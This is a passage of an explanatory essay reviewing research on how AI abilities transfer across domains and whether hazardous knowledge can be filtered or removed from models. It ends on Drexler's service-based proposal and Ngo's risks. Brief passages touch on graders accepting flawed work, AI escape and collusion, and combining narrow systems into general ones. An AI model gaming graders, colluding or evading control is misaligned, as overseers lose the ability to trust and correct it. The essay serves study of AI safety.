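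Petty and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on small models, with five random seeds for each mixture of text and code. In one series the total stayed at 132 billion tokens, so code replaced text. In the other, every model trained on 132 billion tokens of text, and code was added on top. In both series, more code made the models better at arithmetic and at turning sentences into logical formulas, but worse at general knowledge questions and at working out what a speaker was implying. A lack of text can't explain the losses in the second series, because those models all trained on the same amount of it.

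Much bigger models show a different pattern for mathematics. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 trillion tokens and separated plain programs from pages that mix code with explanations. Both versions of the training data included the mixed pages, but one replaced the plain programs with more of everything else. The model trained with the plain programs was much better at programming but scored 14% lower on mathematics benchmarks on average. It did about as well as the other model on school problems but 23% worse on MATH, a set of competition problems.

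The version without programs was trained on more mathematics instead. So the experiment shows that training on plain programs improves mathematical ability less than training on the data they replace, not that it harms that ability. Zhao and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found gains because they counted the mixed pages as code.

The choice of text within a field also affects which abilities improve. When Zhao and colleagues replaced some of the mathematics text with more highly structured examples, mathematics scores rose by 18% on average, while programming scores fell by only about 1%. A developer who wants uneven abilities can therefore adjust the text within a subject as well as include or exclude the whole subject.

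### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward, for example for a correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers, often written by a stronger model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by using each to train Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model that had only been pretrained, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The fine-tuning examples were correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model.

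Both methods raised the average score on four mathematics tests, from 28% to 54% with reinforcement learning and to 50% with fine-tuning on long solutions. On four other reasoning tests, the average rose from 30% to 51% with reinforcement learning and to 45% with fine-tuning. The methods differed most on four tests of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, where reinforcement learning raised the average from 46% to 53% but fine-tuning cut it to 21%.

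Most of the gain in that last group came from ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored only 11%. That score is suspiciously low, because *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 54% for the same base model on the same test. Without ACPBench, the average for other reasoning rises from 37% to 46% with reinforcement learning and hardly changes with fine-tuning.

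This also affects the headline measure of Huan and colleagues, the transferability index:

index = average proportional gain outside mathematics / average proportional gain in mathematics

The reported figure for reinforcement learning and other reasoning is 80%. If the base model's ACPBench score had been 54%, the index would have been about 14%.

Cheng and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning with a similar set of mathematics problems, on the same Qwen model and on Gemma-3-12B, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. The table gives scores before and after training.

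| Test | Qwen, 2025 study | Qwen, 2026 study | Gemma, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 30 → 41 | 29 → 35 | 31 → 31 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 43 → 58 | 42 → 47 | 38 → 36 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 11 → 65 | 54 → 66 | 69 → 65 |
| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 10 → 28 | 12 → 54 | 52 → 79 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69 → 70 | 66 → 60 | 69 → 68 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 36 → 41 | 36 → 29 | 61 → 60 |

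Qwen's gains in coding and science appeared again but were smaller, and two of its other gains became losses. Gemma clearly improved on only one of these six tests, CoQA, though its scores also rose from 43% to 53% on a tool-use test and from 10% to 14% on a second coding test. It gained little in mathematics, two points on one standard test, so there was less improvement to transfer. The two Qwen columns disagree, which suggests that a single training run is weak evidence about transfer.

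### Choosing among strategies

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses by supposing that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on mathematics favours some strategies, and the preference carries over to problems that look similar. In the limit of long training, their model gives

chance of a suitable strategy = (earlier chance of strategies that are both favoured and suitable) / (earlier chance of all favoured strategies)

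Suppose that on some new problem, a model uses algebra 30% of the time, checks every case 50% of the time and relies on common sense 20% of the time. Suppose training then eliminates its use of common sense and keeps the other two methods in the same proportion. If only algebra works on this problem, the chance that the model picks it rises from 30% to 30 / 80 = 37.5%. If only common sense works, the chance that the model picks it falls from 20% to zero.

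Over 240 questions, the average number of different strategies the Qwen model used per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 16% to 33%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. Some of the improvement therefore came from choosing better among things the model could already do. But that doesn't explain all of it, because on BoxNet, a rarely solved puzzle, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

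### Copying another model's answers

Fine-tuning on another model's solutions probably does more damage than reinforcement learning because it changes how a model responds to all kinds of prompts. Huan and colleagues asked their models to write an email resigning from a job. Reinforcement learning had changed the model's ranking of possible next tokens at 14 places in the reply, compared with 158 for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model had also picked up words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which fit a long mathematical solution better than a resignation email.

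Some of the damage may be superficial. After fine-tuning, the Qwen model in the 2026 study fell from 42% to 0% on one science test. But it rose from 42% to 56% on GPQA, another science test, so it had clearly retained its knowledge of science. The first test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, and a model that had learned to reason at length may have reached that limit before finishing.

Supervised training can also transfer well if the examples come from the model itself. *ROSS* (2026) trained a newer Qwen model on its own attempts at mathematics, and its scores improved on every test of code generation and instruction following. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied student models that learn from a teacher model's feedback on their own answers. The students' gains spread further when the teacher came from the same original model, while students with an unrelated teacher improved mainly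 in the subject they practised. How far an ability spreads therefore depends partly on how closely the training matches what the model would already write.

### Mathematics, code, puzzles and conversation

Transfer is more reliable between mathematics and coding than from either to law or medicine. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made three versions of a small model already trained to reason. They trained each version by reinforcement learning on 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, coding or subjects that depend on knowledge. Training on mathematics improved coding more than training on coding improved mathematics. Both kinds of training lowered the model's performance on a group of tests covering law, finance and medicine. The mathematics version gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. A different base model gained 6.5 points in mathematics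 and 1.4 elsewhere, so whether the training helps or harms other abilities can depend on the starting model.

Training on the knowledge problems made the model better at mathematics but worse at the knowledge tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that law, finance and medicine have no common method of reasoning, so practice in some of these subjects doesn't help with the others.

Other studies found that training on mathematics did little to improve other abilities. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), models trained on mathematics barely improved at coding and science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), models scored about 97% on a logic test after training on logic, but only about 30% after training on mathematics or science.

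In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that training Qwen2.5-7B on one kind of task could greatly raise or lower its scores on others. Reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems raised the base model's average on logic puzzles from 9% to 24%. Training on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth raised its score on a mathematics test from 56% to 68%. But training on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target cut its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 70% to 24%.

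Changes like these can be misleading, because a score can also depend on the format of the answers. After the training on ordinary mathematics, the base model's HumanEval score rose from 70% to 82%, while its score on MBPP fell from 65% to 39%. Both benchmarks test short programs, so the fall probably has more to do with how the model presented its answers than with its programming ability. Coding practice also lowered the base model's mathematics score from 56% to 51%, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to answers in the wrong format. The same practice raised the mathematics score from 69% to 72% in a version that already followed instructions.

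Training on ordinary conversation produced the widest transfer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, with rewards for correct answers. They trained another on chat prompts, with rewards from a separate model trained to predict which replies people prefer.

| Test | Before | After mathematics | After chat |
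|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 72 | 80 | 79 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 59 | 83 | 82 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval) | 4 | 30 | 61 |

Chat practice improved mathematics almost as much as practising mathematics did. Reasoning errors on the mathematics test fell from 27% to 20%, so better formatting doesn't explain the gain. But a base model has had no practice at answering questions, and almost any practice may help it use what it already knows. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 chat prompts were enough to produce most of the gain in mathematics and coding. Studies that start from base models may therefore overstate how much a model would gain if it had already practised answering questions.

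### Does transfer follow the reductions?

If task A reduces to task B, training on B should help with A. Many mathematics problems reduce to programming, because a program can calculate the answer. But a language model without tools can't run the program, so it has to work through the steps itself.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared the effects of giving a weak model extra training on 400 billion tokens of code, 150 billion tokens of mathematics, or the code followed by the mathematics. The model then answered MATH problems either directly or by writing a Python program that a computer ran.

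| Extra training | Direct answer | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Code | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| Mathematics | 13.1% | 6.5% |
| Code, then mathematics | 15.3% | 9.4% |

Training on code improved direct answers by 0.6 points and answers with Python by 7.7 points. The new programming skill was therefore of little use for these problems unless the model could use Python to reduce them to programming. As expected, this reduction set only a minimum on performance. Once the model had studied mathematics, it did better by answering directly than by writing programs.

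This matters for narrow AI because a developer who tests a coding model without tools could seriously underestimate its mathematical ability, since users can easily connect it to Python. Python also helps the model with any other task that a program can do, such as searching millions of timetables for one without clashes. It won't supply a medical fact that the model doesn't know and can't look up.

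Transfer also occurs when the model doesn't run any programs. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to their 48,000 mathematics problems, without training for more steps, Qwen scored 46% on AIME 2024, compared with 33% after training on mathematics alone. It improved even though it had practised less mathematics, but this was only one run of each kind. Perhaps coding teaches a model to keep track of intermediate steps.

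Transfer can also run in the opposite direction to this reduction. Zhao and colleagues found that including mathematics text in the training data improved scores on competitive programming problems by up to 37%, probably because these problems require a mathematical idea before anyone can write the program. It also lowered scores by 17% on a test of reasoning about what given programs do. Shared prerequisites explain this pattern better than a reduction from programming to mathematics.

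In Yin and colleagues' results, training on chat brought nearly the full gain in mathematics, while training on mathematics brought less than half of the gain in conversation. This asymmetry resembles the Turing test argument, in which every question reduces to conversation because a judge may ask anything. But the chat prompts covered many subjects, so chat training may have helped more simply because it included more kinds of task.

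### What training environments imply

AI companies now buy large numbers of training environments, which are simulated workplaces or sets of tasks with automatic grading. Mechanize, which builds them, says each one takes an engineer about a week and targets a single weakness observed in a leading model.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes this as a sign that companies expect their models to generalise poorly. Burnham makes a similar argument for the "contingent" world, where each ability takes separate work.

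The other reading is that variety in the training environments produces general ability. Reed (2026) reports in *The Goodhart Singularity* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answers Patel by comparing reinforcement learning with the pretraining of GPT-2, an early language model that learned many tasks from a broad collection of web text. On this view, companies buy many environments for the same reason they once collected many web pages. Mechanize appears to agree, although it builds environments to address one weakness at a time.

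The spending is consistent with both readings. Suppose training in an environment raises a model's score by 10 points on that environment's task and by 0.1 points on each of 100 others. The gain on any one of the other tasks is tiny, but together those gains also total 10 points. A company might buy the environment for the gain on its task or for the combined gain on the others.

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a large Qwen model on 363 office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets and planning schedules. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model also checked its work more often, running formal tests on 73% of the problems instead of 38%.

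That gain means the model solved about 42 more of the 731 problems. It solved 77 that it had failed before, so it must have failed about 35 that it had previously solved. Chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split. The cause is less certain, because before the reinforcement learning the model was trained on 3,000 examples from another model, Kimi K2.6, and may have copied good working habits from it. Ritchie and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data, and they report only one training run.

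*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found similar transfer in a model that learns to predict how a computer will respond to an action. Training it only on text commands raised its score for predicting the results of such commands from 33 to 47, and of web searches from 20 to 32. This gives some support to the idea that a shared world model links abilities. But the gains began within ten training steps, and the model had never done this kind of task before, so the early gains may have come from learning what a prediction should look like.

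Not all habits transfer like this. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), models trained to revise a conclusion after losing the evidence for it improved in the subject they practised, but not reliably in others.

A direct test of the two readings would keep the total amount of training fixed and vary the number of environments. If variety produces generality, scores in unfamiliar fields should rise with the number of environments. The closest result here is from Cheng and colleagues, who found that adding coding problems to the mathematics training raised scores on eight of 11 tests outside both subjects. The average gain across all 11 was 2.7 points. This slightly favours the second reading, but two subjects are far fewer than the hundreds of environments that companies use.

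### Would automated AI research lead to general superintelligence?

Reed argues that models become good at what they practise, and that AI companies lack the material for practising most things. So even if AI systems take over AI research and each generation could build a better one, he thinks superhuman ability in every field need not follow soon afterwards, though many people expect it to.

For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the product. As Reed puts it, "There is no Github for closing a Series B", meaning no public archive shows how people negotiate a round of investment. Building a model that learns more from each example doesn't help with jobs for which there are no examples.

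Reed argues that simulation doesn't solve the problem either. Automated researchers confined to a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulated election or restaurant was realistic, and some of the information doesn't exist until real customers make their choices. The researchers would therefore improve their models' scores on tests that had stopped measuring anything useful. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reed cites a benchmark on which human maintainers would reject nearly half of the software repairs that automatic graders accept. He concludes that general superintelligence is possible but won't arrive until companies use AI throughout the economy.

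A reader replied that Reed assumes generalisation improves smoothly with more data. Small networks sometimes memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learn the general rule, which researchers call grokking. Large models might cross a similar threshold, and nobody knows where it is. The reader added that companies could collect plenty of data from industries where AI is easy to introduce, perhaps including online software.

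The experiments in this section count against the strongest version of Reed's first premise, that models get better only at what they practise. Practice on office tasks improved software repair, and practice on chat improved mathematics. But in nearly all cases, both tasks consist of text or files on a computer, and the model had probably read a great deal during pretraining about the task that improved. None of the experiments tests transfer from computer work to running a restaurant or winning an election, which is where Reed expects it to fail.

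## Can a strong model be built without chosen abilities?

Developers can build a model that lacks most of the factual knowledge in a chosen field. The model loses little general ability, but it loses more in neighbouring fields. Nobody has shown that this works for a skill that many tasks share, such as reasoning or programming. Removal after training is often reversible, so much of the recent research tries to control what a model learns in the first place.

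### When a narrow skill needs broad training

A network can't always learn a narrow skill from examples of that skill alone. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) showed this with an artificial task. The network receives a string of 0s and 1s and has to predict whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. It has to learn which positions count from examples labelled with the right answers.

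Each string had 64 positions and four switches. For each simple skill, one switch was on and the network had to check the four positions assigned to that switch. For the hard skill, all four switches were on and the network had to check all 16 assigned positions together. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the simple skills and the hard one, and 27 learned the hard skill, typically within 200 million examples. They trained another 40 on the hard skill alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples.

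The hard skill is difficult to learn directly because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64. A choice with 15 of the 16 right does no better than guessing, so training gives the network no signal that it is close. A simple skill uses only four positions, which can be chosen in about 635,000 ways. Once a network can compute whether each group of four is odd or even, it only has to combine four answers. Networks with two hidden layers, which could do these two steps in sequence, learned the hard skill much faster than networks with one hidden layer, and more often (27 out of 40, compared with 19).

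If many useful skills have this structure, training only on the wanted skill may never produce it. But the broad training in this experiment added only the four parts of the hard skill. A developer who knew that a skill in chemistry depended on arithmetic and careful reading could teach those and leave out hacking. The experiment is a problem for narrow AI mainly if developers can't identify the prerequisites, or if the unwanted ability is one of them. Michaud and colleagues also call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text.

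### Skills spread across a network

A developer might instead train a broad network and then remove every skill except the one they want. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the small units that make up a network. To test whether each skill does, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two hard skills, each with three simple parts. They then pruned the networks, deleting neurons starting with those that mattered least to the first hard skill.

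The two skills were often entangled. Even after the researchers had deleted as many neurons as they could without ruining the first skill, a little more training could bring back part of the second. The skills could be separated cleanly in only some networks, depending on the random numbers used at the start of training.

Pruning worked better after some extra training on the first skill with a penalty, a technique known as regularisation. This training minimises

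error on the wanted skill + λ × (sum of the sizes of all neurons)

where a neuron's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to whole neurons, so training tends to shrink the unneeded ones to nothing and gather the wanted skill in the rest. After 10,000 steps of this, the researchers could delete more neurons without harming the first skill, and they couldn't recover the second skill at any level of pruning.

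Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialise in Python code. Pruning it and retraining it on Python took much less data than training a model of the same size from scratch. But after enough retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that mattered least to Python, so the model doesn't seem to have a separate set of Python neurons. They showed how to make a language model smaller, but they didn't test what else the pruned models could do, so they didn't show that the models had become narrower.

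### Filtering documents

If a model never learns an ability, nobody has to disentangle it from the others afterwards. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data. Their simple filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,200, which came to 8% to 9% of all documents, many of them harmless. A more selective filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which put some of them back. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

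The target test consisted of questions about biology related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The models answered in two ways, by choosing from a list of four options or by rating each option without seeing the others. Guessing gets about 25% of questions right either way.

| Filter | Target test, options together | Target test, options separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
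| None | 43% | 36% | 45% | 56% |
| Simple | 35% | 24% | 43% | 56% |
| Simple, then selective in the last stage of training | 34% | 27% | 45% | 58% |

When the filtered models rated the options separately, they did little or no better than guessing. When they saw the options together, they kept about half of the original model's advantage over guessing. Some of that remaining advantage may come from clues in the options, since always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the full version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues had dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

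General ability hardly changed. But the models were weak by today's standards and all the same size, so the study can't show how the effect changes with scale.

### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents wastes harmless text and misses short passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Such passages can matter, as when GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous field and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

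A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the model was not trained to predict them. In the sentence "She learned to insert the catheter before lunch", the model would still learn from "before lunch". The stricter version also replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder in the model's input.

The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They answered common health questions correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Their biology scores fell slightly, but their scores in other sciences and the humanities didn't noticeably change. Rathi and Radford also compared models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, and found that filtering tokens had harmed biology performance less than filtering documents.

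*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated both kinds of filtering to compare them with its own method, and found a larger drop in biology ability. The table shows how much filtering increased the models' loss on the correct answers to exam questions. A bigger increase means more lost ability.

| Parameters | Documents: medicine | Documents: biology | Documents: other subjects | Tokens: medicine | Tokens: biology | Tokens: other subjects |
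|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 2.39 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 2.47 | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 2.61 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |

At every model size, both methods reduced biology ability by roughly a quarter to a third as much as medical ability. Filtering tokens removed about twice as much medical ability as filtering documents, but it also did proportionally more harm to biology. This suggests that a developer can't remove most of a model's medical ability and keep its biology intact. It doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, because a document filter strict enough to remove as much medical ability might have harmed biology even more.

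### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. After they filtered individual tokens from its training data, their 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents was less effective, with the model matching an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

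Their larger models also trained on proportionally more text, so compute grew with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold reduction in compute corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with about 22 million parameters. Their smallest model had 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extrapolating the trend to smaller models. A 30-fold reduction corresponds to about 330 million parameters.

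Compute ratios look dramatic because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 10%, a 7,000-fold slowdown means a loss about 50% higher. The ratio can also grow while the gap in loss stays the same. Under the same assumption, a gap of 0.5 amounts to a 29-fold slowdown if the unfiltered model's loss is 3.0, and a 54-fold slowdown if it is 2.5. In Glarou and Jaggi's results, which use a different measure, filtering documents reduced medical ability by about the same amount at every model size. Filtering tokens had a larger effect on larger models, although they used a stricter filter for the largest one.

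*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones in the removed fields but stayed close to them elsewhere. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any kind of text mainly by learning general features of language, which they can learn from other text, and that larger models gain more from the content of the field, which filtered models don't see.

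The trend could still reverse at larger sizes, and today's leading models are far larger than any in these experiments. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that the filter misses. They also found that small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

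Filtering the training data requires a separate training run for every version of a model. Some researchers instead train on all the data but steer chosen knowledge into parts of the network that they can delete. A company could then offer the full model to vetted biologists and one with those parts deleted to everyone else.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Training on biology articles changed only the reserved parts. For a sample of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parts off so the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

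At any given level of general ability, this model performed worse on biology than models trained on filtered data. It needed about 5% more compute than an ordinary model to reach the same general ability. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, its performance fell between a model trained without biology articles and one trained without articles on any of these subjects.

The method also works well when labels are missing. Once the reserved parts have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also changes mainly those parts. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, the rest of the network learned only about as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as it normally would from one million. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

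Forcing a model to store different kinds of knowledge separately can weaken it, though. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a similar attempt to separate memorised passages from general knowledge. The resulting model was worse than an ordinary one even before anything was deleted, apparently because some neurons need to be trained on all of the text.

Roland and colleagues added a separate module for each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching the modules on and off gives 16 versions of the model from one training run. In tests on models with 800 million parameters, versions with modules switched off did about as well on the fields they kept, and about as badly on the fields they lost, as models trained separately on filtered data.

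How much ability a model loses in a removed subject depends on how much that subject has in common with the rest of the training data. In another experiment by Roland and colleagues, a model that had never seen children's stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through training. Most of what helps predict one children's story helps with any other. The researchers accept that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap this much, there may be no way to separate them cleanly.

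### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, altered three models that their developers had already trained, the strongest in any of these experiments. All three are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues added eight experts to every layer, moved hazardous knowledge into them through further training, and deleted them. They then cleaned up some of what remained. The table gives scores before and after these changes. As before, guessing gives 25% on the target tests.

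| Model | Removed field | Target test | MMLU | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Biology | 83 → 32 | 82 → 77 | 86 → 83 |
| Intern-S2 | Biology | 83 → 30 | 85 → 81 | 87 → 84 |
| Gemma 4 | Biology | 79 → 34 | 74 → 69 | 71 → 66 |
| Qwen3.5 | Cybersecurity | 58 → 28 | 82 → 81 | 86 → 83 |
| Intern-S2 | Cybersecurity | 59 → 26 | 85 → 84 | 87 → 84 |
| Gemma 4 | Cybersecurity | 51 → 29 | 74 → 72 | 71 → 54 |

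Removing biology lowered MMLU scores by only four to six points overall, but 57% to 75% of that fall came from ten biology and health subjects that make up 15% of the questions. This implies that scores fell by about 20 points or more in those subjects, compared with one to three points in the others. A developer who wanted an AI for medicine would therefore lose a good deal of what they wanted.

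Mathematical ability mostly remained intact, but removing cybersecurity ability lowered Gemma 4's mathematics score by 18 points. Ordinary further training brought that score back to 70%, so the damage was probably shallow.

### Missing facts and missing skills

Nearly all of these experiments measure knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Reasoning is probably also hard to filter out. Models learn it from texts as varied as legal arguments, detective stories and repair manuals, so a filter that removed every example would leave very little text.

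A missing fact stops a model only if the model can't get it another way, so a reduction can defeat filtering. Answering a medical question reduces to finding the right page and understanding it, and a filtered model can still read. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. An expert could answer them from memory, but anyone else would need the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

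Even if a task requires three missing facts, a model that finds and understands each one 90% of the time will usually get all three, as in the phone-contract example. Removing every trace of those facts from the training data would therefore achieve little unless the developer also controlled what the model could look up.

A strong reasoner can also work out some facts. It could calculate a child's dose of a drug from the adult dose and a rule about body weight. But it couldn't deduce which of two new drugs has worse side effects, because that takes a trial. Filtering therefore protects best against uses that depend on unpublished results or on practical experience that people rarely write down.

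O'Brien and colleagues add that when the facts are easy to find, a model that looks them up may give a malicious user little extra help, because the user could have searched too. This is less reassuring if the hard part is understanding the search results. Even then, Rathi and Radford see a benefit in the model lacking the knowledge, because it has to reason about the forbidden topic at length, which gives monitoring software more to detect.

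Hacking is a harder case than biology because it relies so much on programming, which is a general skill. Jin and colleagues showed that their models could no longer answer questions about cybersecurity, but their general tests didn't include programming. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, the cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the rest of the network still learned from ordinary code. Neither group tested whether a model that programs well but lacks this knowledge could break into a computer. It might well be able to, since finding flaws in programs is part of ordinary programming and the manuals are public. The transfer experiments in the previous section also suggest that practice on other computer tasks could make up for some of what the filter removed.

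Michaud and colleagues connect the prospects for narrow AI to the earlier question of whether general intelligence is one method or a collection of narrow ones. If it is a collection, developers should be able to move the skills they want into a smaller model, but they might not be able to separate those skills if it is a single method. For facts, the filtering results are consistent with a collection. But the tests with abstracts show that the ability to use new facts carries over to fields a model has never studied, as we would expect from a single method.

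### Specialised scientific models

Some strong narrow systems already exist. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, learned from protein sequences and known structures instead of web text. It can't write a program or plan a crime. Like the Go program, it shows that some very hard tasks, including scientific ones, don't require broad training.

These successes are in tasks that suit a narrow system. Every protein sequence comes in the same format, there are many known structures to learn from, and researchers can check a prediction against an experiment. Developing a drug also involves choosing which protein to target, reading what others have tried and designing a trial, and AlphaFold does none of this. So AlphaFold is evidence that developers can make a strong narrow tool for one step of the work, but not that a narrow system could replace the scientist.

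Specialised language models usually start from broad training. Michaud and colleagues observe that the best systems in any field today are general, and that most specialised models are general models with extra training in one field. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) compares two ways of making such models for chemistry, music and mathematical proofs. Mixing the specialist data into general pretraining from the start gave better results than adding it only at the end, and a smaller model could match a larger one. Models made this way also retained more of their general knowledge. Both methods include general pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how good a chemistry model could become without it. But a company that wants the best chemistry model for its money will probably end up with one that can do many other things.

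## Which plans for keeping AI narrow survive the evidence?

Plans that keep chosen facts out of a model, or that limit what a system may do, survive the evidence fairly well. Other plans need a strong general model that lacks a skill such as hacking, which no experiment has yet produced. People can also get around most limits on single systems by connecting several narrow systems to get something general. A cap on general ability avoids that problem, but it works only if abilities are more closely correlated than they seem to be.

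### A general service made of narrow ones

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes the most detailed alternative to a single general system. Its proposal, comprehensive AI services, is a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translation or engineering design. One of these services builds new ones when no existing service can do a job. The collection could eventually do any intellectual task better than people, though no single system would have that range.

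Drexler wants to avoid a single agent that improves itself and has broad aims of its own, but he doesn't rule out developing any particular ability. His plan allows a translation service to know a great deal about the world, which improves its translations, as long as its task stays bounded. He also separates learning a skill from having it, so the developer can keep the ability to learn new tasks and give customers a product with only the skills it needs.

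The plan therefore requires systems to do only their tasks, but it doesn't require their abilities to be separable, so a strong general factor across benchmarks doesn't undermine it. The transfer experiments are more of a problem, because a model trained on office tasks also got better at repairing software. A service built from a general language model can probably do much more than its task requires. Nielsen's imagined translator of mathematics books could only return translations, but a translation service built on a chatbot can return other text unless the developer prevents it, for example by checking that each output is a translation of the input.

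### Can people put the pieces back together?

Suppose a law bans any system that is expert in more than three of ten fields. Four systems can cover all ten fields without breaking the law, and a fifth program can identify the field of each question and send it to the right system. To a user, the five programs look like one system that is expert in all ten fields. Answering a question in any of these fields reduces to two queries to these programs, one to find the right expert and one to ask it.

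Problems that involve several fields at once are harder. A coordinator has to split the problem into parts, send them to the right services and notice when an answer makes no sense. It needs broad understanding but little specialist knowledge, and a language model or a person could do the job. Long projects are still fragile. A 20-step project goes entirely right in 82% of attempts if each step is right 99% of the time, and in 36% if each step is right 95% of the time.

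Drexler accepts that services combine, since he thinks this is the best way to build broad capabilities. He answers the objection by arguing that a group of systems, however capable, has a different structure from a single agent and need not pursue any one goal. Systems can also compete and check each other's work, and he argues that collusion between them is fragile and easy to disrupt.

That is a reasonable answer to the danger of an AI escaping human control. It doesn't help against a person who wants to make a pathogen, who may find a set of harmless-looking services as useful as a general model. Drexler lists this among the risks of his approach. He adds that the services could make it easier to build dangerous general agents, and that the conditions for keeping the whole collection from behaving like an agent need more study.

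The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes other dangers that don't require a general agent in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021). AI might concentrate unprecedented power in a small elite or make catastrophic conflicts more likely. Competition might push organisations to use narrow systems that optimise whatever is easy to measure, until the damage adds up to a slow catastrophe. People might also mistreat AI systems that matter morally. Ngo calls these ideas speculative, but none of the risks depends on how abilities correlate. Separate systems for surveillance, persuasion and logistics could serve a dictator about as well as one system that did all three, so even complete success at keeping AI narrow would leave these risks in place.

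### Tool AI and bounded AI

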